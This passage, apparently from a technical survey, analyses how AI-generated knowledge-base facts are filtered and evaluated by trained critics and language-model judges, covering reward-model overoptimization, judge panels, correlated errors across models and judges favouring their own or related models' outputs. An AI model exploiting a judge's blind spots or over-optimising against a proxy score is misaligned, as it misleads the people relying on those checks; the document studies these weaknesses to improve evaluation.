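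Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a similar result for linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. Their verifier, the critic here, uses a slightly wrong estimate of those numbers and accepts data that roughly fit it. Filtering helps at first because it removes random noise. Over many rounds, if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model's estimate moves to the verifier's. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final estimate.

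The loop therefore improves the model in the long run only if the verifier is closer to the truth than the model was at the start. If the model's estimate starts three units from the truth and the verifier's is one unit off, the model's will end up one unit off. With the same verifier, a model that started half a unit off would get worse.

Yi and colleagues tested this on a model that draws handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on the drawings that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model came close to the quality of one trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. The team also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarised news. Its summaries improved and then levelled off, but the filter compared them with human-written ones, so the experiment doesn't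 show what a biased critic would do to text.

### How hard to push a critic

Research on reward models provides more evidence from language models. A reward model is similar to a critic, but it usually learns from people's choices between two answers. Developers then train a language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers train a model too heavily on a critic's approval. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human labellers. The team trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

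One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed:

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual output. The constant α represents the initial benefit of selection, and β the growing damage from the reward model's mistakes. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training labels reduced the damage.

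One round of filtering produces only a small KL divergence. Keeping a share s of the output gives a divergence of −ln(s), so the strictest cutoff for ATOMIC-10x, which keeps the top 38%, gives 0.97. That is about the same as choosing the best of six answers. If the builder repeated this for ten rounds and the generator learned each filtered set perfectly, the total would be 9.7. This is close to choosing the best of 60,000 answers, the most extreme case that Gao and colleagues tested.

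*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and finds that a similar formula fits them. This evidence depends on a judge, because the study used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score.

Fresh labels make repeated rounds safer. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers split the same total optimisation into k rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln(k). Four rounds would give twice the benefit of two. They based the calculation on their formula for reinforcement learning, a different method of optimisation, and did not test it experimentally.

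As a safeguard, I2D2's published algorithm retrains the critic on newly labelled statements in every round. New labels can expose falsehoods that have become common since the last round, but only if the raters recognise them as false. Gao and colleagues' experiment does not capture this problem, because it defines the gold model's preferences as the truth.

More labels help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

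√(min(ln M, K))

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation adds risk but little benefit. Matching limits have been proved for a simplified model, and in tests on language models with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in the results.

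The formula applies to comparisons, so it is only a rough guide for critics that learn from accept-or-reject labels. For 10,000 labels, about as many as the ATOMIC-10x and I2D2 critics had, ln M is 9.2. Doubling that limit would take 100 million labels and would increase the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The limit is lower if each label gives information about only some of the statements.

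Someone running such a loop would probably gain more from a few hundred human ratings of the generator's unfiltered output after each round than from a much larger training set for the critic. The ratings would show when accuracy stops rising, as long as the raters can recognise the errors that the critic misses.

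## Language models as judges of generated facts

A judge is a general language model that checks facts by following written instructions, whereas a critic learns what to accept from thousands of labelled examples. The builder gives the judge a triple, explains what counts as true, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format. Because the judge needs no training labels, checking can begin as soon as the prompt is ready.

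*BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for the judges that helped evaluate its system for predicting missing facts in knowledge graphs. Each judge receives a triple and a few text excerpts. It must return "true" only if the excerpts clearly support the exact claim, "false" only if they clearly contradict it, and "uncertain" otherwise. It also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, a list of the excerpts it relied on, a warning if the dates don't match, and a reason of at most 40 words.

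To use such a judge as a filter, a builder keeps the triples marked "true" and deletes the rest. To produce an accuracy figure, the builder draws a random sample and reports the share marked "true". This figure depends on how the builder counts the "uncertain" verdicts. If a judge marks 800 triples true, 100 false and 100 uncertain, the figure is 80% when the uncertain ones count as failures and 89% when the builder leaves them out.

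A model's verdict can also depend on whether a fact is written as a triple or as a sentence. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to judge candidate facts for existing knowledge graphs. One false candidate placed the pistachio tree in a plant family called Theophrastaceae. Mistral-7B rejected it when it was written as a triple but accepted it when it was written as the sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree".

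Turning triples into sentences can introduce errors. When Ieng and colleagues simply asked a language model to rewrite 500 triples, it changed the meaning of 38, sometimes by turning a false triple into a sensible sentence. A judge would then approve the corrected sentence while the false triple stayed in the knowledge base. Telling the model to keep the meaning even if the triple was false eliminated the problem in that sample. Commonsense triples need the same care, because relation codes such as oWant have to be put into ordinary words before a judge can interpret them.

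Builders can let one model judge facts from memory, require several models to agree, restrict the judge to supplied evidence, or test it on human-labeled triples. Many pipelines combine these methods. Most of the recent examples below concern encyclopedic or scientific facts, for which a correct answer usually exists, so they are better evidence of how judges work than of how accurate they are about everyday life.

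### One model judging from memory

In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) built small knowledge graphs to test whether a language model still reveals a fact after someone has edited it out. One graph starts from the fact that Harry Potter went to Hogwarts. A language model proposes related triples, and people normally remove the false ones. To save work, the team tried having GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, remove them instead.

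GPT-4o accepted 71 triples that human verification found correct and 10 that it found incorrect, and missed 12 correct ones. Its precision was 71/81, or 88%, and its recall (the true-pass rate t) was 71/83, or 86%. With only 81 accepted triples, the margin of error for the precision is about seven percentage points.

The false-pass rate f cannot be calculated, because it depends on how many incorrect triples GPT-4o rejected:

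f = 10 / (10 + incorrect triples rejected)

If the judge rejected 90 incorrect triples, f is 10%, and the judge was a good filter. If it rejected 10, f is 50%. If it rejected only one, a builder who accepted every triple would have got the same 88% precision without losing any correct triples. Precision and recall therefore can't show whether a judge improved a collection unless readers also know how accurate the collection was beforehand.

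Baser and colleagues estimate that using the judge for intermediate checks and people for a final check would cut human effort by 70 to 75%. In their timing test, people took four to five minutes to verify a small graph, so this would save three or four minutes per graph. Small errors also added up, and the graph built with the judge had 109 correct chains of reasoning between the two ends of the starting fact, compared with 133 in the human-verified version.

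Ieng and colleagues tested judging from memory on four knowledge graphs. They removed a random fifth of each graph's triples and checked whether Mistral-7B could tell removed triples from other candidates. Each test set had 500 candidates, half of them removed triples. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a test where half the statements are true, a judge that accepts everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. On CoDEx-M, a graph of facts from Wikidata, Mistral-7B scored 0.68 when it judged sentences from memory, about the same as accepting everything, and 0.62 when it judged triples, which is worse. Larger and newer models contain much more factual knowledge, so this is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. It is still relevant to builders with millions of triples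 to check, who often choose small models because they are cheap.

### Requiring two models to agree

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, used the language model Qwen3-14B to extract triples from a neuroscience textbook. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, then judged whether each triple was accurate in the context of the book. Each model wrote out its reasoning and ended with "yes" or "no". From an initial batch of 8,000 triples, the pipeline kept the 6,157 that both models accepted.

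Stephen and Jha call the removed triples faulty, but the counts alone don't establish this. If each of the two judges independently rejected a tenth of the good triples, the pair would keep only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of a flawless collection and remove the other 19%, which is not far from the 23% that the pipeline removed. The removed triples could be mostly errors or mostly good, and a human check of a hundred of them would narrow this down considerably.

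Requiring two judges to agree can only make a filter stricter. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of good triples and 20% of bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, both judges accept 81% of the good triples and 4% of the bad, so the ratio t/f rises from 4.5 to about 20. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second judge changes nothing. Choosing models from different companies, as Stephen and Jha did, probably helps, but such models still learn from much of the same text.

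The pipeline used the same two judges to check triples from GraphMERT, a small model that proposed new connections based on the existing ones. These connections go beyond what the textbook states explicitly, so the judges presumably had to rely more on their own knowledge. The finished graph has 19,755 triples, and Stephen and Jha used it to write questions for training another model. A mistake that both judges missed could therefore be treated as a correct answer in the training data.

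### Restricting the judge to evidence

Mistral-7B did better when Ieng and colleagues gave it related triples from the same graph. Its F1 on CoDEx-M rose from 0.68 to 0.91 for sentences and from 0.62 to 0.84 for triples. Scores peaked with three related triples, and long lists lowered them because they included irrelevant material.

This evidence comes from the graph itself, so it mostly shows whether a candidate fits what the graph already contains. If a knowledge base already has many entries in which people catch colds from cold air, a judge that retrieves them may approve another. Retrieval also helped much less on the one test graph that a language model had written, a private collection about economics and policy. The best score there was 0.68, about the same as accepting every candidate would score. That graph is sparse, so it may have contained little relevant evidence.

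In OMNIA, the judge only sees candidates that have passed a cheaper filter. The pipeline looks for entities that share a fact and copies the other facts of each to the rest of the group. For instance, remdesivir and chloroquine both inhibit the virus that causes COVID-19, so every other claim about one drug becomes a candidate for the other. A model called TransE then scores each candidate. It represents entities and relations as lists of numbers, or vectors, which it has adjusted so that for known facts:

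head + relation ≈ tail

The further a candidate is from satisfying this, the less plausible it is, and the pipeline discards candidates beyond a chosen distance.

On CoDEx-M, the pipeline generated about nine million candidates, including 8,476 of the removed triples. TransE discarded 71% of all candidates and 41% of the removed triples. About one in 520 of the remaining 2.6 million candidates was a removed triple.

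A judge that scores well on a test set with equal numbers of true and false triples can do badly on a pool like this. Suppose the F1 of 0.91 comes from 91% precision and 91% recall. Then t is 91%, f is 9%, and the judge multiplies the odds that a triple is good by about ten, raising them from one in 520 to roughly one in 50. About 98% of the accepted triples would therefore not be among the removed facts. Some of these would still be true, since no graph records every fact, but probably not nearly enough to make the accepted set reliable. At the six seconds per candidate that this version took, judging all 2.6 million candidates would also take about six months on a single machine.

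Generators of commonsense triples produce a much larger share of good output before filtering. About 78% of ATOMIC-10x's unfiltered triples were good, so a judge with the same t and f would raise the accept rate to about 97%. The same judge can therefore produce an almost useless collection or a very good one, depending on how much of its input is good.

Shihab and colleagues used evidence from outside the graph. For each triple, they collected descriptions of its entities and relation, along with up to three text excerpts, then froze this evidence so that every judge received the same material. The judges had no access to the web, the correct label, the scores of the system under evaluation, or one another's answers.

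A model told to use only the evidence may not comply. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, ran a small question-answering test in which the retrieval step sometimes missed facts the model needed. A capable model could still answer from memory, which made the failed retrieval look successful. Requiring judges to cite their excerpts, as BLADE does, makes reliance on memory easier to detect, but someone must still check that the excerpts support the verdict.

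Judges may also overlook additions that the evidence does not support. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, had two recent models check whether a text faithfully described a small set of triples, and compared the results with human labels for 220 texts. The judges found missing facts about as well as people did and caught contradictions and altered names, but they did not detect unsupported elaboration. The study tested whether models could check a text against triples rather than whether they could tell if a triple is true, but the failure is relevant here because fluent generators tend to add plausible details that no source mentions.

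Evidence is harder to find for commonsense knowledge, because few texts state that someone who goes jogging needed to put on shoes. Under BLADE's rules, the correct verdict for many such triples would be "uncertain", and a filter that keeps only "true" would throw out the most obvious entries first. A builder could relax the rules and let the judge infer the answer from stories that mention runners tying their laces, but the judge would then be relying partly on its own common sense again.

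### Testing the judges on labelled facts

BLADE has the most thorough test of its judges. Its panel consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shihab and colleagues used 2,000 labelled facts from CoDEx-M to choose the prompt and voting rules, then tested the panel on 20,622 others, half true and half false. The labels came from the dataset's creators.

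The strict voting rule accepts a verdict only if all three judges agree, each is at least 80% confident, and each cites evidence. The lenient rule also allows two judges to decide when the third is uncertain, as long as their average confidence is high enough. If one judge returns "true" and another "false", neither rule gives a verdict. The team did not use a fourth model to break ties, because a forced answer would hide the disagreement.

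The paper reports how many true and false facts received each verdict, so t and f can be calculated directly. "Uncertain" counts as a rejection here.

| Judge or rule | True-pass rate (t) | False-pass rate (f) | t / f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 11% | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 9% | 8.9 |
| All three, lenient rule | 84% | 8% | 10.1 |
| All three, strict rule | 63% | 3% | 18.6 |

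The strict panel keeps more good entries and fewer bad ones than the ATOMIC-10x critic at its strictest cutoff, where t was 47% and f was 6%. The comparison is unfair to the critic, which had to predict what raters would find plausible without any evidence to consult. But it shows that a panel of 2026 models can be a strong filter when the facts are checkable.

In the published counts, GPT-5.6 Sol was uncertain about exactly 825 true facts and 825 false ones. The numbers of true and false facts are also equal for Claude Sonnet 5 (619 each), Gemini (1,031 each) and the two voting rules. Five such ties are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Dividing each judge's rounded percentage of uncertain verdicts equally between true and false facts gives exactly the published numbers, so the counts may have been reconstructed from summary figures rather than tallied directly. If so, the rates in the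 table are approximate.

Before the test, Shihab and colleagues set the criteria the panel had to meet to be used on unlabelled triples. Its definite verdicts had to be at least 90% accurate, averaged over true and false facts, and each type of verdict had to be at least 90% precise. The panel also had to reach a definite verdict on at least 45% of the facts, with a kappa (agreement between judges beyond chance) of at least 0.60. The strict panel passed with 94.7% accuracy, definite verdicts on 67% of the facts and a kappa of 0.69. None of the judges would have met the accuracy requirement alone. Setting criteria in advance is good practice because it prevents a team from choosing them afterwards to fit its judge's results.

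The panel's errors overlapped heavily. Each judge gave a definite wrong answer on 10 to 11% of the facts. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on only about 24 of the 20,622 facts. Under the strict rule, they confidently agreed on a wrong answer for 731. Some overlap is unavoidable, since all three read the same excerpts and a few of the official labels may be wrong, but agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

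BLADE was trained partly on plausibility scores that Meta's Llama-3-70B had given to triples, so judges that scored triples as Llama did would make BLADE look better than it was. Shihab and colleagues therefore excluded Llama models from the panel and decided that a correlation above 0.80 between Llama's scores and the judges' would be a warning sign. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.48.

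This is reassuring, but the threshold was easy to meet. The judges' correlations with each other were only 0.64 to 0.71, even though they had read identical evidence. Correlation also doesn't separate shared correct answers from shared mistakes. It can be high because two excellent judges are usually right, and it can be low overall even when two mediocre judges share a particular misconception. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that moderate correlation does not make the panel independent ground truth.

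They then gave the panel 4,000 candidate facts that were missing from five knowledge graphs. Under the strict rule, it accepted 354 as true. The 95% precision from the test does not apply to these, because probably far fewer than half of the candidates were true. If 10% were true, acceptance would raise a candidate's odds of being true from 1:9 to about 2:1, so only about 67% of the accepted candidates would be true.

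A quarter of the candidates were selected at random, limited to entities of a suitable type. The panel accepted 30 of these 1,000. With a false-pass rate of 3.4%, it would have accepted about 34 even if all of them were false. Random falsehoods may be easier to reject than the ones in CoDEx-M, so some of the 30 are probably true, but the panel's verdicts can't show how many. The panel accepted 132 of the 1,000 candidates that BLADE ranked highly and a rival system did not, which is stronger evidence that some are true.

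### Who produced the accuracy figure

A judge can filter a knowledge base while people evaluate the result, or it can do both the filtering and the evaluation. To separate these roles, the table lists who or what decided whether entries were correct for each published figure.

| Source | Published figure | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues (ATOMIC-10x) | 96.4% of filtered triples accepted | Three human raters per triple |
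| Hu and colleagues (encyclopedic facts) | 92.8% true | A judge with web search |
| Hu and colleagues, smaller sample | 94.5% true | Human check |
| Stephen and Jha | 6,157 of 8,000 triples kept | Two judges |
| Baser and colleagues | 88% precision for the judge | Human verification |
| Ieng and colleagues | F1 of up to 0.91 for the judge | Whether the triple was in the original graph |
| Shihab and colleagues, test | 94.7% accuracy for the panel | Labels from the dataset's creators |
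| Shihab and colleagues, new facts | 354 of 4,000 accepted | Three judges |

Only the first three rows give estimates of how much of a finished collection is correct. The others show how well a judge performed or how many entries it kept.

Commonsense projects have been slower to adopt prompted judges for filtering. CANDLE still relied on Vera, a trained critic, but *Commonsense on Demand* uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater, so the resulting figure is that model's judgment. A judge's accept rate tells readers little unless they also know the judge's t and f on similar statements.

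### Cost, consistency and knowledge

The strongest practical argument for judges is their low cost. Shihab and colleagues put the cost of their three-judge panel at roughly $500 to $1,500 for 79,866 verdicts on 26,622 triples, or about two to six cents per triple. At the rates West and colleagues paid, three human ratings cost about ten cents. The judges were also given several paragraphs of evidence for each triple, while the human raters had about six seconds and no evidence.

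Checking every entry in ATOMIC-10x this way would still cost about $120,000 to $360,000, at least 20 times what it cost to generate them. Judging short triples without evidence or using a single small model would be cheaper. With a trained critic, most of the expense is in collecting labels. The 10,000 ratings for the ATOMIC-10x critic cost at most $1,700, after which scoring another million triples costs very little. The same $1,700 would buy between 90,000 and 270,000 verdicts from one BLADE judge. A judge is therefore cheaper for a small collection. For one with millions of entries, it may make more sense to have a judge label a few thousand triples and train a critic on those labels, although the critic would also learn the judge's mistakes.

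Model judges can also be more consistent than a changing group of workers. GPT-3's accept rate fell by five points between two rounds of human rating, partly because different people took part. A builder who keeps the same model, prompt and settings can compare two versions of a knowledge base without this problem. But providers sometimes change the model offered under the same name, which is why Shihab and colleagues recorded the exact version that answered each request. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues point out that judges' answers can vary at random, depend on the order of the options, and be biased towards text from the judge's own model family. These concerns apply mainly to judges that compare two answers, but random variation and bias towards the judge's own model family could affect verdicts on single triples too.

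A model's judgments can also be consistent without being accurate. Three people tend to misread different triples, so asking all three reduces errors, but a model asked three times mostly gives the same answer, even when it is wrong.

The third advantage is that a large language model's training text covers many more professions, illnesses and local customs than any three raters have read about. Few Mechanical Turk workers could say whether a given brain region produces dopamine, and the ATOMIC-10x critic learned to reject triples that its raters found too unfamiliar to judge. A language-model judge could accept accurate entries that a hurried panel would reject, so when the two disagree about such entries, the judge is not necessarily wrong. A builder could send the disputed entries to people who know the subject.

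The advantage is smaller for ordinary situations, which people know from experience. The best recent evidence comes from Baghel and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with eight students about as well as the students agreed with each other. A good 2026 judge is therefore comparable to one more careful rater, but not to a panel, whose majority is more reliable than its individual members.

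Even the best model often misjudged the somewhat implausible events in that small test. Some of those errors would be harmless in a filter, because the filter would still reject a somewhat implausible event that the judge called clearly implausible. Others would let bad entries through, and the published score doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Someone building a filter would need to know how the judge handles the borderline entries that the generator produces.

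Measuring how often a judge passes bad triples takes many human labels when the generator is usually right. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 triples contains only about ten bad ones. If the judge passed three of those ten, its estimated false-pass rate would be 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Builders can get a better estimate by asking people to label extra triples that the judge rejected or that several judges disagreed about, provided they correct the rates for the uneven sampling.

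## When the generator and the judge make the same mistakes

A judge's accept rate depends on how much of the knowledge base is true and on how the judge treats true and false entries. If π is the share of entries that are true, and t and f are the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates, its overall accept rate, q, is:

q = πt + (1 − π)f

Suppose 78.5% of the entries are true, which is the share that raters accepted in unfiltered ATOMIC-10x, and the judge passes 95% of them. If it also passes 30% of the false entries, its accept rate is:

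q = 0.785 × 0.95 + 0.215 × 0.30 = 81%

If the judge passes 70% of the false entries, q rises to 90%. The same knowledge base therefore scores nine points higher with the worse judge.

The false-pass rate f also depends on which falsehoods the judge is given. A judge might pass 5% of random falsehoods, such as "bricks can fly", but 70% of those from a generator that learned the same wrong associations as the judge. As a result, the less accurate of two generators can have the higher accept rate. Suppose the judge passes 95% of true statements. Generator A is right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 30% of its errors. Generator B, which comes from the same model family as the judge, is right only 75% of the time, but the judge passes 80% of its errors. The accept rates are then 82% for A and 91% for B.

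The problem is most obvious when the same judge filters a knowledge base and then evaluates it. The judge has already accepted every remaining entry, so its accept rate is 100%, apart from any random variation in its answers. In the first example, only 92% of the remaining entries would be true if f were 30%, and only 83% if f were 70%.

Using a different judge for the evaluation helps only if that judge makes different mistakes. A second judge with the same t of 95% and f of 30% would accept 90% of the filtered entries if its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, and 100% if its errors were exactly the same.

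### What a second judge adds

A builder can also keep only the entries that two judges both accept. The benefit depends on conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an entry is true, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. In that case, the share of false entries that pass both judges is the product of the shares that pass each one, and the same holds for true entries.

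With a t of 95% and an f of 30% for each, two conditionally independent judges both accept 90% of the true entries and 9% of the false ones. The precision of the filtered collection is:

(0.785 × 0.9025) / (0.785 × 0.9025 + 0.215 × 0.09) = 97%

If their errors coincide completely, the precision stays at 92%.

Overall agreement, like BLADE's correlation check, is a poor measure of shared errors, because the two judges in this example would give the same verdict 84% of the time even though they are conditionally independent.

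Conditional independence can fail even if the judges share no training text, because some falsehoods are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the false entries are obvious enough that both judges reject them, and each judge independently accepts 60% of the other half. Each still has an overall f of 30%, but both accept 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18% of the false entries, twice the 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% expected if conditional independence held. The precision is then 95% instead of 97%.

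### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

It would save a lot of human work if researchers could estimate t and f from the judges' votes, without labelled entries. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this with human raters, such as several doctors who assess the same patients. Applied to judges, it works as follows:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each entry as provisionally correct.
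2. Estimate each judge's t and f by comparing its verdicts with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability that each entry is true, giving more weight to judges with better estimated rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes on an entry. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so the data contain seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are π and a t and f for each judge, so the votes are just enough to determine them. Two judges provide only three numbers for five unknowns. The method also requires assuming that the judges do better than chance, because the votes would fit equally well with "true" and "false" swapped.

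This count works only if the judges are conditionally independent. Otherwise, the correlations between their errors add more unknowns, and three judges' votes no longer determine the answer.

Suppose three judges each have a t of 95% and an f of 30%. They wrongly reject different true entries, but they all accept the same false ones. Solving the equations for their votes as if they were independent gives these estimates:

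| | Actual value | Estimate from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries that are true (π) | 78.5% | 85% |
| True-pass rate (t) | 95% | 95% |
| False-pass rate (f) | 30% | 0.1% |

The method counts false entries as true when all three judges accept them, so the judges appear almost perfect at rejecting falsehoods. The wrong estimates also fit the votes exactly, so a researcher would see no warning sign in the data. A fourth judge would let the researcher detect some kinds of overlap, but false entries accepted by all four would still look much like true ones.

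### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how close real models come to the extreme case of complete overlap. They compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

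| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline for judging shared errors, because a good test includes wrong answers that look right, and two unrelated models could both choose the same one. Builders still have to worry about shared errors whatever their cause, since the generator can produce a plausible falsehood and the judge can accept it.

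On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added about seven points to a pair of models' agreement on wrong answers, and having the same basic architecture added about eight. On HELM, sharing a company added only two points, and accuracy mattered more. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for an average pair.

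Choosing judges from different companies, as Stephen and Jha did for their neuroscience graph, is therefore sensible but may not help much if both judges are strong. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

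More recently, in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to verify statements about closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of professional basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They made false versions by changing the numbers. This table shows how often both models accepted a false version.

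| Subject | Both accepted it | Expected if errors were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock index | 3.0% | 0.9% | 3.3 |
| Basketball | 17.2% | 7.5% | 2.3 |
| Lottery | 40.2% | 29.1% | 1.4 |

The third column follows from the published percentages and ratios. The ratio falls as the models make more errors, partly because its maximum possible value also falls. For example, if each model accepts half of the false statements, the ratio cannot exceed two.

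The basketball result is closest to the earlier example, since each model accepted roughly 27% of the false scores. Two judges with an f of 30% whose errors overlapped by the same ratio would jointly accept about 21% of the false entries, and requiring both to accept an entry would raise precision from 92% to 94%. That is about two fifths of the improvement that independent judges would provide.

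Some of the overlap probably comes from mixing easy and hard questions, because both models are less accurate on older games. A knowledge base also mixes easy and hard entries, so this does not make the comparison unfair. But the false scores were random alterations, and a second model may be more likely to accept a generator's own errors.

### How judges rate models similar to themselves

Shared errors affect which models a judge rates highly. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as the judge and treating its multiple-choice answers as the answer key for all the others. A model then gets credit whenever it chooses the same answer as the judge, even if that answer is wrong.

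Suppose a judge is 80% accurate and scores another model, which is 60% accurate, by how often their answers agree. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, the model's score is 55 + 5 = 60%, which equals its true accuracy. If they do so on 60% of those questions, its score is 55 + 9 = 64%.

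The judge can also underrate a model more accurate than itself, because it marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge's accept rate can therefore be too low for a knowledge base from a generator more accurate than the judge.

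In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to knowledge-base checking. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions to answer in free text, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. They also had the models answer the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

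The similarity measure is a version of kappa. Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the real ones but made unrelated mistakes. For two models that are each right half the time on questions with ten options, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 ≈ 28%. If they agree on 50% of the questions, their similarity is (0.50 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.31. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

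Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because the more accurate models were also more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, depending on the judge.

In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But in the multiple-choice test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

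The accept-rate formula gives a sense of how lenient the judge must have been. Even if it accepted every correct answer, reaching 71% when only 41% are correct requires an f of at least:

f = (0.71 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 51%

The same calculation for the Llama model gives at least 33%. The calculation assumes the models were as accurate in free text as in multiple choice. They may have been less accurate without options to choose from, in which case the judge accepted even more wrong answers.

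Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warn that people may rely more on automated judges just as the judges' errors become more alike. The models in that comparison are now old. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also shared more errors than chance would produce, but that does not show whether errors are still becoming more similar as models improve.

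### Favouring familiar text

A judge may also prefer text from its own model because of how the text is written. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose the better summary in pairs that contained one of its own and one by another model or a person.

Differences in quality cannot fully explain how often the models preferred their own summaries. If, for example, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 preferred its own 60% of the time, at least one model would be overrating its own summaries, because the two rates add up to more than 100%. The rates for the actual pairs of models also added up to more than 100%.

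GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. To test whether this recognition causes models to prefer their own summaries, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own, even when the labels were swapped.

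This kind of bias is probably weaker for knowledge-base entries. A triple such as "X goes jogging / X needed / to wear running shoes" leaves little room for a recognisable style. Judges also usually see one triple at a time. When Panickssery and colleagues showed the models one summary at a time, only GPT-4 recognised its own to any useful extent. Their study measured judgements of quality, so a model could have favoured its own summaries without accepting anything false.

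Shared errors are harder to remove than a preference for familiar wording. Rewording every triple before it reaches the judge would hide the generator's style but leave the claim unchanged. If both models associate air travel with crashes, rewording "X's plane crashes" will not help.

The bias can also pass to a student model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

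To measure the bias, Li and colleagues compared how often two judges preferred the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The "preference leakage score" is the average of this 20% and the equivalent result for Gemini's student.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
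|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama do not necessarily mean that these judges are unbiased. The measure only detects differences between two judges, so if both favoured both of their students equally, the score would still be near zero. Comparing their verdicts with human verdicts could distinguish shared bias from no bias.

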